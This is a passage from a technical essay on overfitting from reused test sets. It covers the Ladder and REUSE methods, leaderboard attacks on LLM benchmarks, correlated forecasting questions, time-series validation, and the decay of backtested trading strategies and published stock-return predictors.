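The method is too coarse for comparing forecasters. In the simulation, its answers could be off by up to the threshold of 0.04. If the real difference between the two sets were 0.01, the algorithm would return the score from the training questions, which the team may already have overfitted. The formal guarantee is weaker still, because the published proof requires more than a million held-out examples to guarantee an error below 0.1 on 50 checks with a budget of one, at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues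 say the proof's constants are not meant for direct use, and they used much smaller ones in their simulation.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, limits what a competition leaderboard reports. The leaderboard only needs to be accurate about the best score so far, so the Ladder ignores submissions that don't clearly improve on it. The organizer chooses a step size, say 0.01, and computes each submission's loss on the hidden data. If the loss is lower than the previous best by more than the step size, the organizer announces it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step size. Otherwise, the organizer repeats the previous best.

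A loss between 0 and 1 can fall by 0.01 at most 100 times, so however many systems a team submits, all but 100 of the replies must be "no change", which removes most of the branches from the tree. The attack fails for the same reason. About 250 of 500 random lists score above 50%, but on average only about seven beat every list before them, so the attacker has few lists to combine. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 4,000 hidden labels. An ordinary leaderboard gave the final vote a heavily inflated score, while the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from picking the best of the random lists.

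Blum and Hardt prove that, with k submissions and n questions, the error in the reported best score grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so the bound depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes about eight times as many questions, compared with four times as many for a fixed list of submissions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduces the factor of eight to a little under six by adding randomness.

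Choosing the step size is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that automatically sets it to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. For forecasters whose paired Brier differences have a standard deviation of 0.065, that would be about 0.0015 on 2,000 questions. A step that small is useful, but Blum and Hardt describe this version as a heuristic, and their theorem doesn't cover it. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, and only a few of the top ten places changed. The contest had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm when a leaderboard is already accurate.

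People who pay attention only to clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder to their own results. Blum and Hardt suggest this is one reason heavily reused benchmarks often show much less overfitting than the worst case. Hardt and Recht add that real systems tend to get the same questions wrong, so many branches of the tree lead to nearly the same predictions.

### Counting what the test data revealed

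The Ladder's guarantee is an application of a more general theorem, which Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, trace to Dwork and colleagues. Suppose that everything a team learned from the test data amounts to one of M possible messages, and that someone could have listed those messages before seeing the data. Each message leads the team to one particular system, so at most M systems could ever result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final system's test loss is then within

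√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

of its true loss. This is the formula for a fixed list, with M in place of k.

Suppose Osprey's developers have 2,000 independent yes-or-no questions, and after each of 50 trials they learn only whether it beat the best so far. There are M = 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of replies, about 10¹⁵. With δ = 0.05, ln(2M/δ) is 38.3. Dividing by 4,000 and taking the square root gives a bound of 0.098 on the error in accuracy. If they had seen exactly how many questions each trial got right, there would have been 2,001 possible replies each time, and the bound would have been 0.31.

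A team can improve the bound by agreeing to stop after a certain number of improvements, since this rules out most sequences of replies. Bertran and colleagues allow 50 trials and seven improvements, and get 0.047 for the last of these on 5,000 examples. On 2,000 it would be 0.074. (One-bit feedback need not hold back a search: in their experiments, AI research agents that received it did about as well as agents that saw full scores.)

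All of these figures are much too large to separate competing forecasters, whose Brier scores differ by about 0.01. Reducing 0.098 to 0.01 would take about 190,000 questions. The figures are large partly because the theorem allows for losses anywhere between 0 and 1, while the difference between two similar forecasters is usually small. With the standard deviation of 0.065 for paired differences, the same counting argument gives about 0.013. That is still larger than 0.01, and it relies on the bell curve being accurate almost nine standard deviations from the mean.

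The error in the developers' score may be much smaller than 0.098, because that bound covers the most damaging search possible with 50 one-bit replies. An ordinary search might inflate the score by 0.003. The developers can't tell from the theorem which kind of search they ran.

### Accepting only proven improvements

A newer method, REUSE, applies the counting argument to each decision to replace one version of a system with the next. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces it for an AI agent that repeatedly proposes changes to itself, tests them on a fixed set of tasks, and keeps those that pass. The agent receives only the decision to accept or reject each change. REUSE divides a total permitted chance of error, such as 5%, among all the comparisons that could arise under every possible history of acceptances.

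The chance of error allowed for each comparison shrinks quickly. Suppose there is one proposal per round and two have been accepted by the tenth round. Those two acceptances could have occurred in the nine earlier rounds in 36 ways. After dividing by 36, and again for the number of rounds and acceptances, the method allows this comparison about a one-in-a-million chance of error. If the old and new versions get different results on a tenth of 2,000 tasks, the new one has to be better by nearly four percentage points for the method to accept it reliably.

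Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a forest-classification problem, in 200-round searches where a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round. Under one of the competing methods, 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. REUSE accepted no such changes, and its final systems were within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives, so its strictness did little harm there. But if a forecasting team were looking for improvements of a single percentage point, REUSE would usually reject them.

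### Several ways to be best

The Ladder protects against overfitting because a single overall score rarely improves by much. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that reporting several scores, as many benchmarks do, can remove this protection.

A leaderboard for forecasters might give separate Brier scores for politics and economics and let users decide how much weight to give each. One forecaster scores 0.10 on politics and 0.30 on economics. A later one scores 0.18 on both and takes the lead under equal weights. A third scores 0.30 on politics and 0.10 on economics. It is no better overall than the original leader, but it is now the best for anyone who cares only about economics, so the leaderboard has to report it. With more criteria there are more ways to be best, so the leaderboard reports more submissions, and each report reveals something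 about the hidden questions.

Allouah and Duchi calculate how many test questions a leaderboard needs to keep the best scores accurate over k adaptive submissions, when users can weight the criteria however they like. If the number of criteria is fixed, the requirement grows like log k. Once the number of criteria exceeds a constant multiple of log k, the requirement grows like √k, the same rate as for giving every submission an accurate score. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. Even the √k rate requires carefully designed noise, and a leaderboard that publishes raw scores can need a test set that grows in proportion to k, as the coin-flip attack shows. Naming only the winner, without publishing scores, doesn't avoid the √k requirement.

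They then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. The attacker built thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigned every question to one of two existing models. After seeing the leaderboard's feedback, the attacker combined the promising routers by majority vote. In one condition, the leaderboard showed a router's overall score only if that score set a new record. In the other, it showed a router's score on each criterion if no earlier submission had matched or beaten the router on all of them. A "false winner" is a final router that came first on the reused questions but not on held-out questions.

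| Benchmark | False winners, overall records only | False winners, separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The final router did not come first on the held-out questions in any of the 250 trials per benchmark. The difference made by feedback is clearest on HELM Lite, where almost no random router set an overall record, so the attacker usually had no feedback to use. With separate scores, though, the leaderboard revealed about 13,000 of the roughly 33,000 routers.

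Requiring a clear margin of improvement helps, but less when the leaderboard reports separate scores than when it reports only an overall score. When Allouah and Duchi required a gain of half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4% with overall scores and 66.8% with separate ones. Their attacks used up to 32,768 submissions designed to exploit the leaderboard, and they leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. Still, a forecasting team that studies its scores by topic, time horizon and question type is using the more detailed kind of feedback, so it can't assume that ignoring small overall gains will protect it from overfitting.

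### Where past events break the assumptions

The numerical guarantees above assume that the test questions are independent draws from a fixed population. Forecasting questions from the same period are not independent, since a single election can decide dozens of them. This dependence undermines both the error formulas and Thresholdout's noise, which is scaled to hide the influence of any one question. If an election decides 50 questions, hiding their combined influence takes about 50 times as much noise.

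The guarantees also apply only to further questions from the same population, so they would not have covered Osprey's move from spring to autumn.

A further assumption is that the answers influence the search only through the feedback the team counts. Kaggle can hide the labels on a set of photographs, but developers of forecasting systems have lived through the test period. Someone who remembers that central banks left interest rates alone may write a prompt that favours "no change" before scoring anything. Limiting the team to 50 one-bit replies doesn't prevent this.

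Dwork and colleagues prove that if every fixed version has at most a probability β of getting a misleading score, then M possible messages raise this probability to at most M × β, however the questions are related. Dependence between questions does change β, however. On 2,000 independent questions, the chance that a fixed version's score is off by 0.10 is below 10⁻¹⁷, which stays under 1% even when multiplied by 2⁵⁰, the number of possible messages from 50 one-bit replies. If the same questions carry only as much information as 200 independent ones, the corresponding limit is about 4%, and five one-bit replies raise the bound above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

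## Why one stretch of history is a small test set

Two thousand questions about the first half of 2026 provide far fewer than 2,000 separate pieces of evidence, because one event can affect many answers. If a central bank unexpectedly raises interest rates, questions about mortgages, the exchange rate and the finance minister's job may all have surprising answers. Test photographs for a classifier are nearly independent, since a mistake on one reveals little about the next. A team can also take more photographs, but it can't rerun the first half of 2026 to see how a forecaster would have done if the bank had left rates alone.

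### Counting correlated questions

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Suppose n questions fall into groups of m, the groups are independent, and any two scores within a group have correlation ρ. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent questions that would carry the same information, is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The denominator comes from the variance of a group's average. If each score has variance σ², the average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. When the scores are correlated, each shares some of its random variation with the other m − 1, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

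For 200 questions in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 2.8 and the effective sample size is about 71. The smaller effective sample size increases selection inflation. With 200 independent questions and a shared baseline, the best of 50 equally good prompts should appear to gain 0.007 in Brier score. If the prompts' score differences have the same correlation within groups, the best prompt should appear to gain 0.012.

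Writing more questions about the same events soon adds little information. As the number of questions about one event grows, together they approach the information in 1/ρ independent questions, which is five when ρ is 0.2. A team that writes 100 questions on each of its 20 events, instead of ten, has 2,000 questions but an effective sample size of 96. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured an extreme case, in which a language model rated each answer ten times. Depending on the model and prompt, the ten ratings held as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty would have raised the effective number of ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

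The formula is an approximation, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes when applying it to test prompts written from shared templates. Finding ρ is the harder problem. A team can estimate it by grouping questions by event and checking how much the group averages vary, but this misses anything that affected the whole period. Suppose a calm economy creates a correlation of 0.02 between every pair of questions. All 200 questions then form a single group with an effective sample size of 40, and adding more questions from that period could never raise it above 50. The team can't detect this correlation from the period's scores, because the calm shifted them all together and there is no second period for comparison.

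### Betting on the election

Paleka and colleagues argue that shared causes also change which forecaster wins. In September 2024, for example, a system might be asked about events in the following year, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster estimates the probability of each event under each possible winner, then averages the two, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. A forecaster that treats one candidate's victory as certain will do better than the honest one across these questions if that candidate wins, and worse otherwise. When the election is a toss-up, the overconfident forecaster has about an even chance of beating the honest one, even though its forecasts are worse on average.

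Their toy model makes this exact. Someone secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, every later flip has a two-thirds chance of heads, and otherwise a one-third chance. Three forecasters predict the later flips, always giving heads a probability of 2/3, 1/3 or 1/2. Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic score, but the Brier score ranks the forecasters in the same order:

| Probability given to heads | Expected score if the secret coin was heads | If it was tails | Average |
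|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score, but over enough flips it almost never wins. More flips don't help because any two have a correlation of 1/9, so even a million are equivalent to at most nine independent flips.

The winner of a 2022 human forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers that maximized the chance of winning, at the expense of accuracy on individual questions. Choosing the best-scoring prompt for an AI system can reward similar bets even when nobody intends them. If 50 prompts happen to lean in different political directions, the search for the best one will favour those that leaned the way the election went. Paleka and colleagues say it's unclear how far current language models make such consistent bets, because their answers to related questions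 are often inconsistent.

The proposed remedy is to test on several separate periods, each with its own simulated start date. Changing only the dates on which questions resolve isn't enough, because a forecaster that starts in September 2024 can make the same bet on the election whether the questions resolve in spring or autumn 2025. The start dates have to be far enough apart that the election is still uncertain in only one of the tests.

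In the toy model, a bold forecaster gains 0.028 over the honest one when it is right and loses 0.083 when it is wrong. Over three periods with separate secret coins, it has to be right every time to come out ahead, which happens one time in eight, compared with one in two for a single period. But if a team tries 50 prompts that each lean at random in each period, at least one will almost certainly lean the right way in all three. Several periods therefore protect much better against a lucky forecaster than against a long search, so the team still needs a period that it didn't use in the search.

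### Methods for data in time order

Finance has dealt with these problems for longer. In *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*, Lopez de Prado (2018) distinguishes between replaying history as it happened and using past data to simulate scenarios that never happened.

The usual replay is walk-forward testing. The analyst fits a strategy on the earliest data, tests it on the next stretch, adds that stretch to the training data, and repeats:

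| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | train | train | test | | |
| Round 2 | train | train | train | test | |
| Round 3 | train | train | train | train | test |

A rolling version drops the oldest data as it moves forward. In *The GT-Score*, Sheppert (2026) trains trading rules on four years of data, skips 30 days, tests on two years, and then moves everything forward by one year, for nine rounds.

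Walk-forward testing never trains on the future, so it can't test on the earliest part of the record. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) proves that if no training data come from after the test, the share of the record in the smallest training set and the share ever used for testing add up to at most one. In the table, these shares are two fifths and three fifths. To test on year 1 as well, the analyst would have to train on later years.

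Cross-validation does exactly that. It divides the record into blocks and tests on each in turn, training on all the others, including later ones. This is risky because an outcome takes time to arrive. If the label for 20 April is the return over the following month, it shares most of its days with the label for 1 May. A model that trains on the first has partly seen the second. Purging removes training examples whose outcome windows overlap those of the test examples. An embargo removes a further stretch after the test block, because prices can go on reacting to events in the test block for some time. With outcomes that take a month, a test on May and June looks like this:

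| | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-validation | train | train | test | test | train | train | train |
| With purging | train | removed | test | test | removed | train | train |
| With purging and an embargo | train | removed | test | test | removed | removed | train |

Li shows how much the gap between training and test data matters using 3,000 random returns, which are unpredictable by construction. The model predicted the sum of the next 20 returns by copying the answer from the most similar point in its training data. When Li assigned points to five test sets at random, the predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with the outcomes, because the most similar point was usually a close neighbour that shared most of the same 20 returns. When Li used five unbroken blocks instead, the correlation was 0.004, although the model trained on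 just as much future data. In a separate test with no gap, the correlation was 0.34. It fell to 0.13 when Li removed two training points on either side of each test point, and to 0.01 when Li removed ten. Li recommends a gap as long as the outcome takes to arrive, plus two or three times the period over which the data stay noticeably correlated.

Combinatorial purged cross-validation uses the blocks to build several alternative histories. With four blocks, an analyst can hold out two at a time in six ways, purging at each boundary:

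| Split | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | test (path 1) | test (path 1) | train | train |
| 2 | test (path 2) | train | test (path 1) | train |
| 3 | test (path 3) | train | train | test (path 1) |
| 4 | train | test (path 2) | test (path 2) | train |
| 5 | train | test (path 3) | train | test (path 2) |
| 6 | train | train | test (path 3) | test (path 3) |

Each block is used for testing three times, so the results form three complete paths through the record and give the analyst a spread of scores instead of one. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) holds out eight of ten blocks at a time, which gives 45 splits and 36 paths. It uses 21 days for each purge and embargo.

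According to *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025), a 2024 comparison by Arian and colleagues found this method better than the alternatives at limiting overfitting, though walk-forward testing remains the industry standard. That comparison used artificial data, for which researchers can generate as many histories as they like. On real data, all 36 paths contain the same crashes and election results. Comparing the paths shows how much a score depends on the training data, but not how the strategy would have done if an election had gone the other way.

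### What carries over to language models

Walk-forward testing works for the parts of a forecaster that its developers tune themselves. For example, they can write a prompt or fit a correction for overconfidence using questions from January to June, then test it on questions from July. This doesn't work for the underlying language model, because nobody can remove what it learned about the last three years to get the answers it would have given in 2023. Developers therefore can't test on any year before its training cutoff, though a finance team would have used those years.

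Purging also applies to forecasting questions. If a question opens in May, before the test period, and resolves in August, during it, developers should leave it out of development because its answer contains information about the test period.

An embargo is much less useful. It works in finance because the influence of one day's prices on later ones fades, and a few weeks may be enough. Facts in text don't fade like this. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on who won an election and then has to forecast who will win the primaries. The answer follows from the election result. Cross-validation that trains a language model on later events is therefore unsafe however wide the gap. It could still be reasonable for a simple correction with one or two adjustable numbers, which has little room to store facts.

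Even without leaks, training a model on data from after the test period can make its test results misleading when conditions change. Li points out that such a model has trained on data from the conditions in which it is tested, which a deployed system will never be able to do.

Training on events in date order doesn't fully solve the problem either. By the time the model reaches an event in June, it has learned what happened in May, so it practices forecasting a few weeks ahead but not a year ahead.

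### Whether to trust the newest scores

A team with several years of dated results has to decide how much the old ones should count. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested this with 19 open models and 12 dated datasets, using each model's scores on earlier years to predict its score on the next. The models' tasks included classifying patents, matching court citations and answering biomedical questions, but not forecasting events.

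| Method of prediction | Average error, by year | Average error, by month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Most recent score only | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Chronos-2, a model that forecasts time series | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

Recent scores also led to better choices between models. Thomas and colleagues counted how often each method picked a model more than two points worse than the best available. With yearly data, using the most recent score or Chronos-2 roughly halved that rate compared with averaging all earlier scores. Averaging did worst on a task that involved classifying scientific papers by title. It led to choosing Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years tested, though Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on was the best model in ten of them. Llama had scored highest on the oldest papers, and those early scores kept its average above Qwen's.

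With monthly data, however, picking the model with the best latest score worked worse than using the long-run average, even though the latest score was the better predictor. Much of its advantage came from predicting how hard the next month would be for every model, which doesn't help choose between them. After Thomas and colleagues removed the errors that all 19 models shared, the latest score's advantage in prediction fell from 20% to 3%. Chronos-2 kept more of its advantage and also chose models better than the average did.

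These weren't true replays of past decisions, since most of the data are older than the models. Thomas and colleagues partly addressed this with a check on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems. When they used only months after each model's training cutoff, the latest month's score still had 39% lower error than the average. For a forecasting team, recent questions are more relevant, but there are fewer of them and they are more likely to share causes.

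### General relativity as a test set of one

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test that is an extreme case of this problem. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. The test has only one held-out outcome, and the proposal doesn't limit the number of attempts.

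When a model is tested on whether it can derive general relativity from a library with nothing later than 1911, the main worry is that everyone running the test knows the answer. They can keep adjusting the training data, the prompts and the hints until the model succeeds, and each adjustment can bring in a little of what physicists learned later. Ordinary luck is a smaller worry. A system can guess an election result half the time, but it won't produce the field equations by chance, so a full derivation from an uncontaminated library would be impressive even on the thousandth try.

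Early attempts show both this problem and plain leakage. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that an independent researcher trained on text from before 1900. The researcher gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, along with the thought experiment about a lift that later helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed. Any success would have been partly due to the choice of the lift thought experiment. Another team built a model limited to knowledge from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Wrongly dated documents and digitization errors were a known difficulty in that project.

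A success would also not show how well the same system would do on other discoveries. Testing that would take more discoveries with different cutoff dates, which is again Paleka and colleagues' remedy, but there have been few breakthroughs on this scale.

### Splitting two years of questions

Suppose Osprey's developers have 24 months of questions, with 50 opening each month and each resolving within a month. Their language model's training ended before the first question opened. They could divide the questions like this:

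| Months | Purpose | Questions | Versions scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Development | 600 | any number |
| 13 | Gap | 50, unused | none |
| 14–18 | Selection | 250 | ten finalists, once each |
| 19 | Gap | 50, unused | none |
| 20–24 | Sealed | 250 | the winner and the current system, once |

The gaps between periods have the same effect as purging, because every development question resolves before the selection period starts and every selection question resolves before the sealed period starts. If a long-running event such as a war produces questions in more than one period, the developers should keep the questions from only one period and drop the rest.

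They run development as three four-month rounds, each with its own simulated start date. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026), a protocol for trading strategies, requires a strategy to pass in most of its walk-forward rounds and rules it out if the result in any round is disastrous. Under the same rule, an Osprey prompt would have to beat the current system in at least two rounds and not do badly in the third. A prompt that bet everything on one outcome in each round could win two rounds and still be rejected for its result in the third.

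The developers then test the ten best prompts on the selection period. If its 250 questions come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, they provide about as much information as 89 independent questions. With the same paired differences as before (a standard deviation of 0.065 per question), the best of ten equally good finalists should appear to beat the current system by about 0.008. The developers use this score only to pick the winner.

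Before opening the sealed period, they write down which prompt won, which system it has to beat and how they will score both. Because they test only one new prompt, the result has no selection inflation, provided that nobody used their own memory of those months to design the prompt. But the sealed questions carry only as much information as about 89 independent ones, so the measured improvement has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.013. They could easily fail to distinguish an improvement of 0.010 from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 930 sealed questions, or more than 18 months of them.

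So two years of questions can support a long search or a precise final test, but not both. The developers could shorten development, look only for larger improvements, or freeze the winning prompt and continue scoring it on new questions as they resolve. Once they have used the last five months for the final test, they can add those months to the development set, but they will need later months for the next sealed test.

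Switching language models can take away much more of their test data. If the new model's training ended in month 15, the first 15 months are no longer safe to test on, and only nine months of the two years are left. Paleka and colleagues observe that developers are releasing models sooner after their training cutoffs and replacing them faster, so the period available for backtesting a leading model is getting shorter.

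## What happened to backtested trading strategies on later data

Investors have picked strategies from backtests for decades, so researchers can check how those strategies did afterwards. Most did worse than in their backtests, often by more than half. Selection inflation explains part of the drop, but a strategy can also stop working because other traders copy it or because market conditions change. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

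### Strategies that went live

Quantopian was a website where anyone could write a trading algorithm and test it on past prices. In *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues tested 888 of these algorithms on at least six months of prices from after their backtests. Sharpe ratios in the backtests explained less than 2.5% of the variation in Sharpe ratios on the later prices.

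That figure is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because six months of returns measure an annual Sharpe ratio with a standard error of about 1.4. Even a backtest free of overfitting would predict the later ratio poorly. Later performance also fell further short the more backtests an author had run on a strategy, which is harder to attribute to noise. Selection inflation would produce this pattern, but the number of backtests was not randomly assigned, and the authors who ran the most may have differed in other ways, such as preferring complicated strategies.

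Investment banks use backtests to sell strategies to large investors. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, followed 215 of these strategies and found that the median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73% once it went live. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. LeCompte's summary of the study, *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives a median ratio of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. Only 18 strategies did as well as their backtests, and 65 had negative live ratios. Investors commonly halve a backtested Sharpe ratio, but for most of these strategies the halved figure would still have been too high.

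Selection alone could produce a drop of this size. With 10.7 years of data, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.31, so a drop of 0.89 is 2.9 standard errors. Picking the best of about 300 independent, equally good versions would inflate the Sharpe ratio by that much on average, according to the formula for K(N). A computer search can easily try that many, but the study doesn't establish how many the banks tried.

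The 2008 financial crisis is another possible cause of the fall in performance. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median fall was still 62% when Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez compared only the last three years of each backtest with the first three live years. This doesn't rule out the crisis, because the first three live years of a strategy launched in 2006 or 2007 include 2008. But the fall was about 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Overfitting explains this difference more naturally than the crisis does, because designers can try more versions of a strategy that has more rules and settings.

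*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) covers a much larger sample of 1,726 strategies from ten institutions. After adjustment to the same volatility, their average return was 4.1% in the last year of the backtest and 1.0% in the first live year. Liu attributes the drop mainly to banks' tendency to launch a type of strategy after a good run, which then ends. Returns improved by about 0.8 percentage points for strategies launched when similar ones had been doing unusually badly, and fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points for those launched after the strongest runs.

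Liu's regressions support the launch-timing explanation less well than Liu claims. Liu defines decay as the live return minus the backtest return, so a larger fall is a more negative number. The coefficient on a strong prior run is positive, which means that strategies with such a run fell less than similar strategies, but Liu interprets it as a larger fall. The explanation therefore rests on the simple comparison of groups, which has wide margins of error.

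Exchange-traded funds that follow similar rules also did worse relative to the market after launch. LeCompte's *How to Avoid Stupid Beta?* summarizes a 2022 study by Arnott, Ko and Wu, in which the funds' model portfolios beat a standard benchmark by about 2% a year in the three years before launch and roughly matched it in the five years after. Launching strategies that have recently done well is a form of selection on past performance, even if the provider tried only one version of each, so a correction based on the number of versions would miss it.

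### Published predictors of stock returns

Papers in finance journals have reported hundreds of company characteristics that seem to predict which shares will do well, such as a recent rise in price or a low price relative to figures in the company's accounts. Researchers usually test a predictor by buying the shares it ranks highest and betting against those it ranks lowest.

These papers allow a comparison that the bank strategies don't, because the data end several years before the paper comes out. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used this gap to study 97 predictors, which had earned an average of 0.58% a month in the original samples:

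| Period | Average length | Fall from the original return |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 27 years | |
| End of sample to publication | 5 years | 26% |
| After publication | 13 years | 58% |

Between the end of a study's sample and its publication, the data are new but few traders know about the result. Any return that was only luck should already have disappeared by then, so McLean and Pontiff attribute at most a 26% fall in returns to statistical bias. They call this an upper limit because some traders read drafts or find the pattern themselves. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points of the fall to traders who learned from the publication.

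Several other findings support this account. After publication, investors traded the relevant shares more and sold short more of those the predictor ranked lowest. Returns fell less when the shares were costly to trade. Returns still fell 53% after publication when McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the average of all predictors in the same month, so a general decline in predictors' returns doesn't explain the drop.

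The split between bias and trading is imprecise, however. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, point out that the 26% has a standard error of around 10 percentage points because the gap before publication is short. The true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 46%.

They use the speed of the decline to separate luck from a real change in what the predictors earned. A predictor's return in one month is almost unrelated to its return three months later, so a lucky streak should end within months of the end of the sample. In their data, returns were down by about 25% after three years, 40% after five and 50% after ten. The slow part of the decline must therefore be a real change. McLean and Pontiff found that returns in the first 12 months after the sample were about as high as before, which also counts against a large role for luck, though a single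 year is a noisy measure.

### Whether most of the findings were false

In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) catalogued 316 published or circulated factors, their term for variables that explain differences in returns. The usual standard for each was a t-statistic of about 2, meaning an average return twice its standard error. A worthless factor passes that test about 5% of the time. Harvey and colleagues estimate that 71% of all the factors researchers tried never appeared in their sample, mostly because they failed.

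After allowing for these missing attempts, they calculate that a new factor needs a t-statistic between 3.18 and 4.01, depending on the correction. They recommend at least 3.0, with a lower threshold for factors derived from economic theory, since a theory leaves less room to search. They conclude that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false."

Chen and Zimmermann argue that the published t-statistics are too large to be explained by luck alone. Of the 207 predictors they reproduced, 74 have t-statistics above 4. A worthless predictor exceeds 4 about once in 16,000 attempts, so researchers would have needed more than a million attempts to find 74 by luck.

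They also estimate how much luck the published results contain. Each t-statistic is the sum of a true value and sampling noise, and the noise has a variance of 1. If the true values have variance σ², luck makes up on average

1/(1 + σ²)

of any observed t-statistic. When nearly all predictors are worthless, σ² is close to zero and almost everything is luck. The wide spread of the published t-statistics implies that σ is about 3, so luck accounts for a tenth of the average published return. In an earlier paper, Chen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, put the figure at 12.3%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

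Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen separately reached a similar result. They examined 153 factors in 93 countries and, according to Liu's summary, found that most held up on other data. Chen and Zimmermann calculate that the three researchers' estimates imply that luck accounts for about 13% of published returns.

Harvey and colleagues' own model also gives 13%, and implies that only 6.3% of published factors are false. Chen and Zimmermann argue that people who call most findings false are confusing "false" with "not significant under a strict test". In a simulation of the model, 81% of the factors that pass the old bar but fail the new one are real. Chen and Zimmermann say the new bar is high because it allows only 1% false discoveries, and that a bar of 2.3 would be enough for 5%. That can't be the whole explanation, because Harvey and colleagues get 3.05 even with a 5% target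 and a more lenient correction. Still, even if most published factors are real, a bar of 3.0 can be sensible for an investor who would lose a lot on a false discovery.

Other estimates give luck a larger role. LeCompte, in *Modeling the Level of Snooping Bias in Asset Pricing Factors*, reports that a 2021 model by Harvey and Liu suggests cutting published returns by about a third. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, looked for traits that predict which factors will decline and found that year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in how far Sharpe ratios fell. Later papers may be more overfitted, or they may attract traders faster, so this result fits either explanation. Liu describes the study as finding an average fall of 43%, mostly from overfitting, which is hard to reconcile with Chen and Zimmermann's 10 to 15%.

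Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as the original result. McLean and Pontiff measured each predictor's decline from the return they could reproduce, and 12 of their 97 predictors had weak returns even on the original dates. Harvey and colleagues argue that these 12 have lost the entire return the papers reported. Chen and Zimmermann followed the original methods more closely, and their t-statistics matched the published ones on average, so outright errors in the published results are probably rare.

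### What was left after 2005

The newest study is the bleakest for investors. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, took about 200 published predictors and calculated the median monthly return before trading costs:

| | All shares | Larger companies only |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| After 2005 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Most large funds can only trade the larger companies in any quantity, and even small trading costs would wipe out 0.07% a month.

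Chen and Welch then applied the same kind of luck adjustment to the predictors' t-statistics for larger companies after 2005. These t-statistics had a variance of 1.09, hardly more than the 1 that noise alone would produce, so luck accounts for about 92% of any predictor's return. The best predictor earned 0.66% a month, which the adjustment reduces to 0.06%. An investor who picked the best published predictor from this period would have been picking almost entirely on luck, even if every predictor had once been real.

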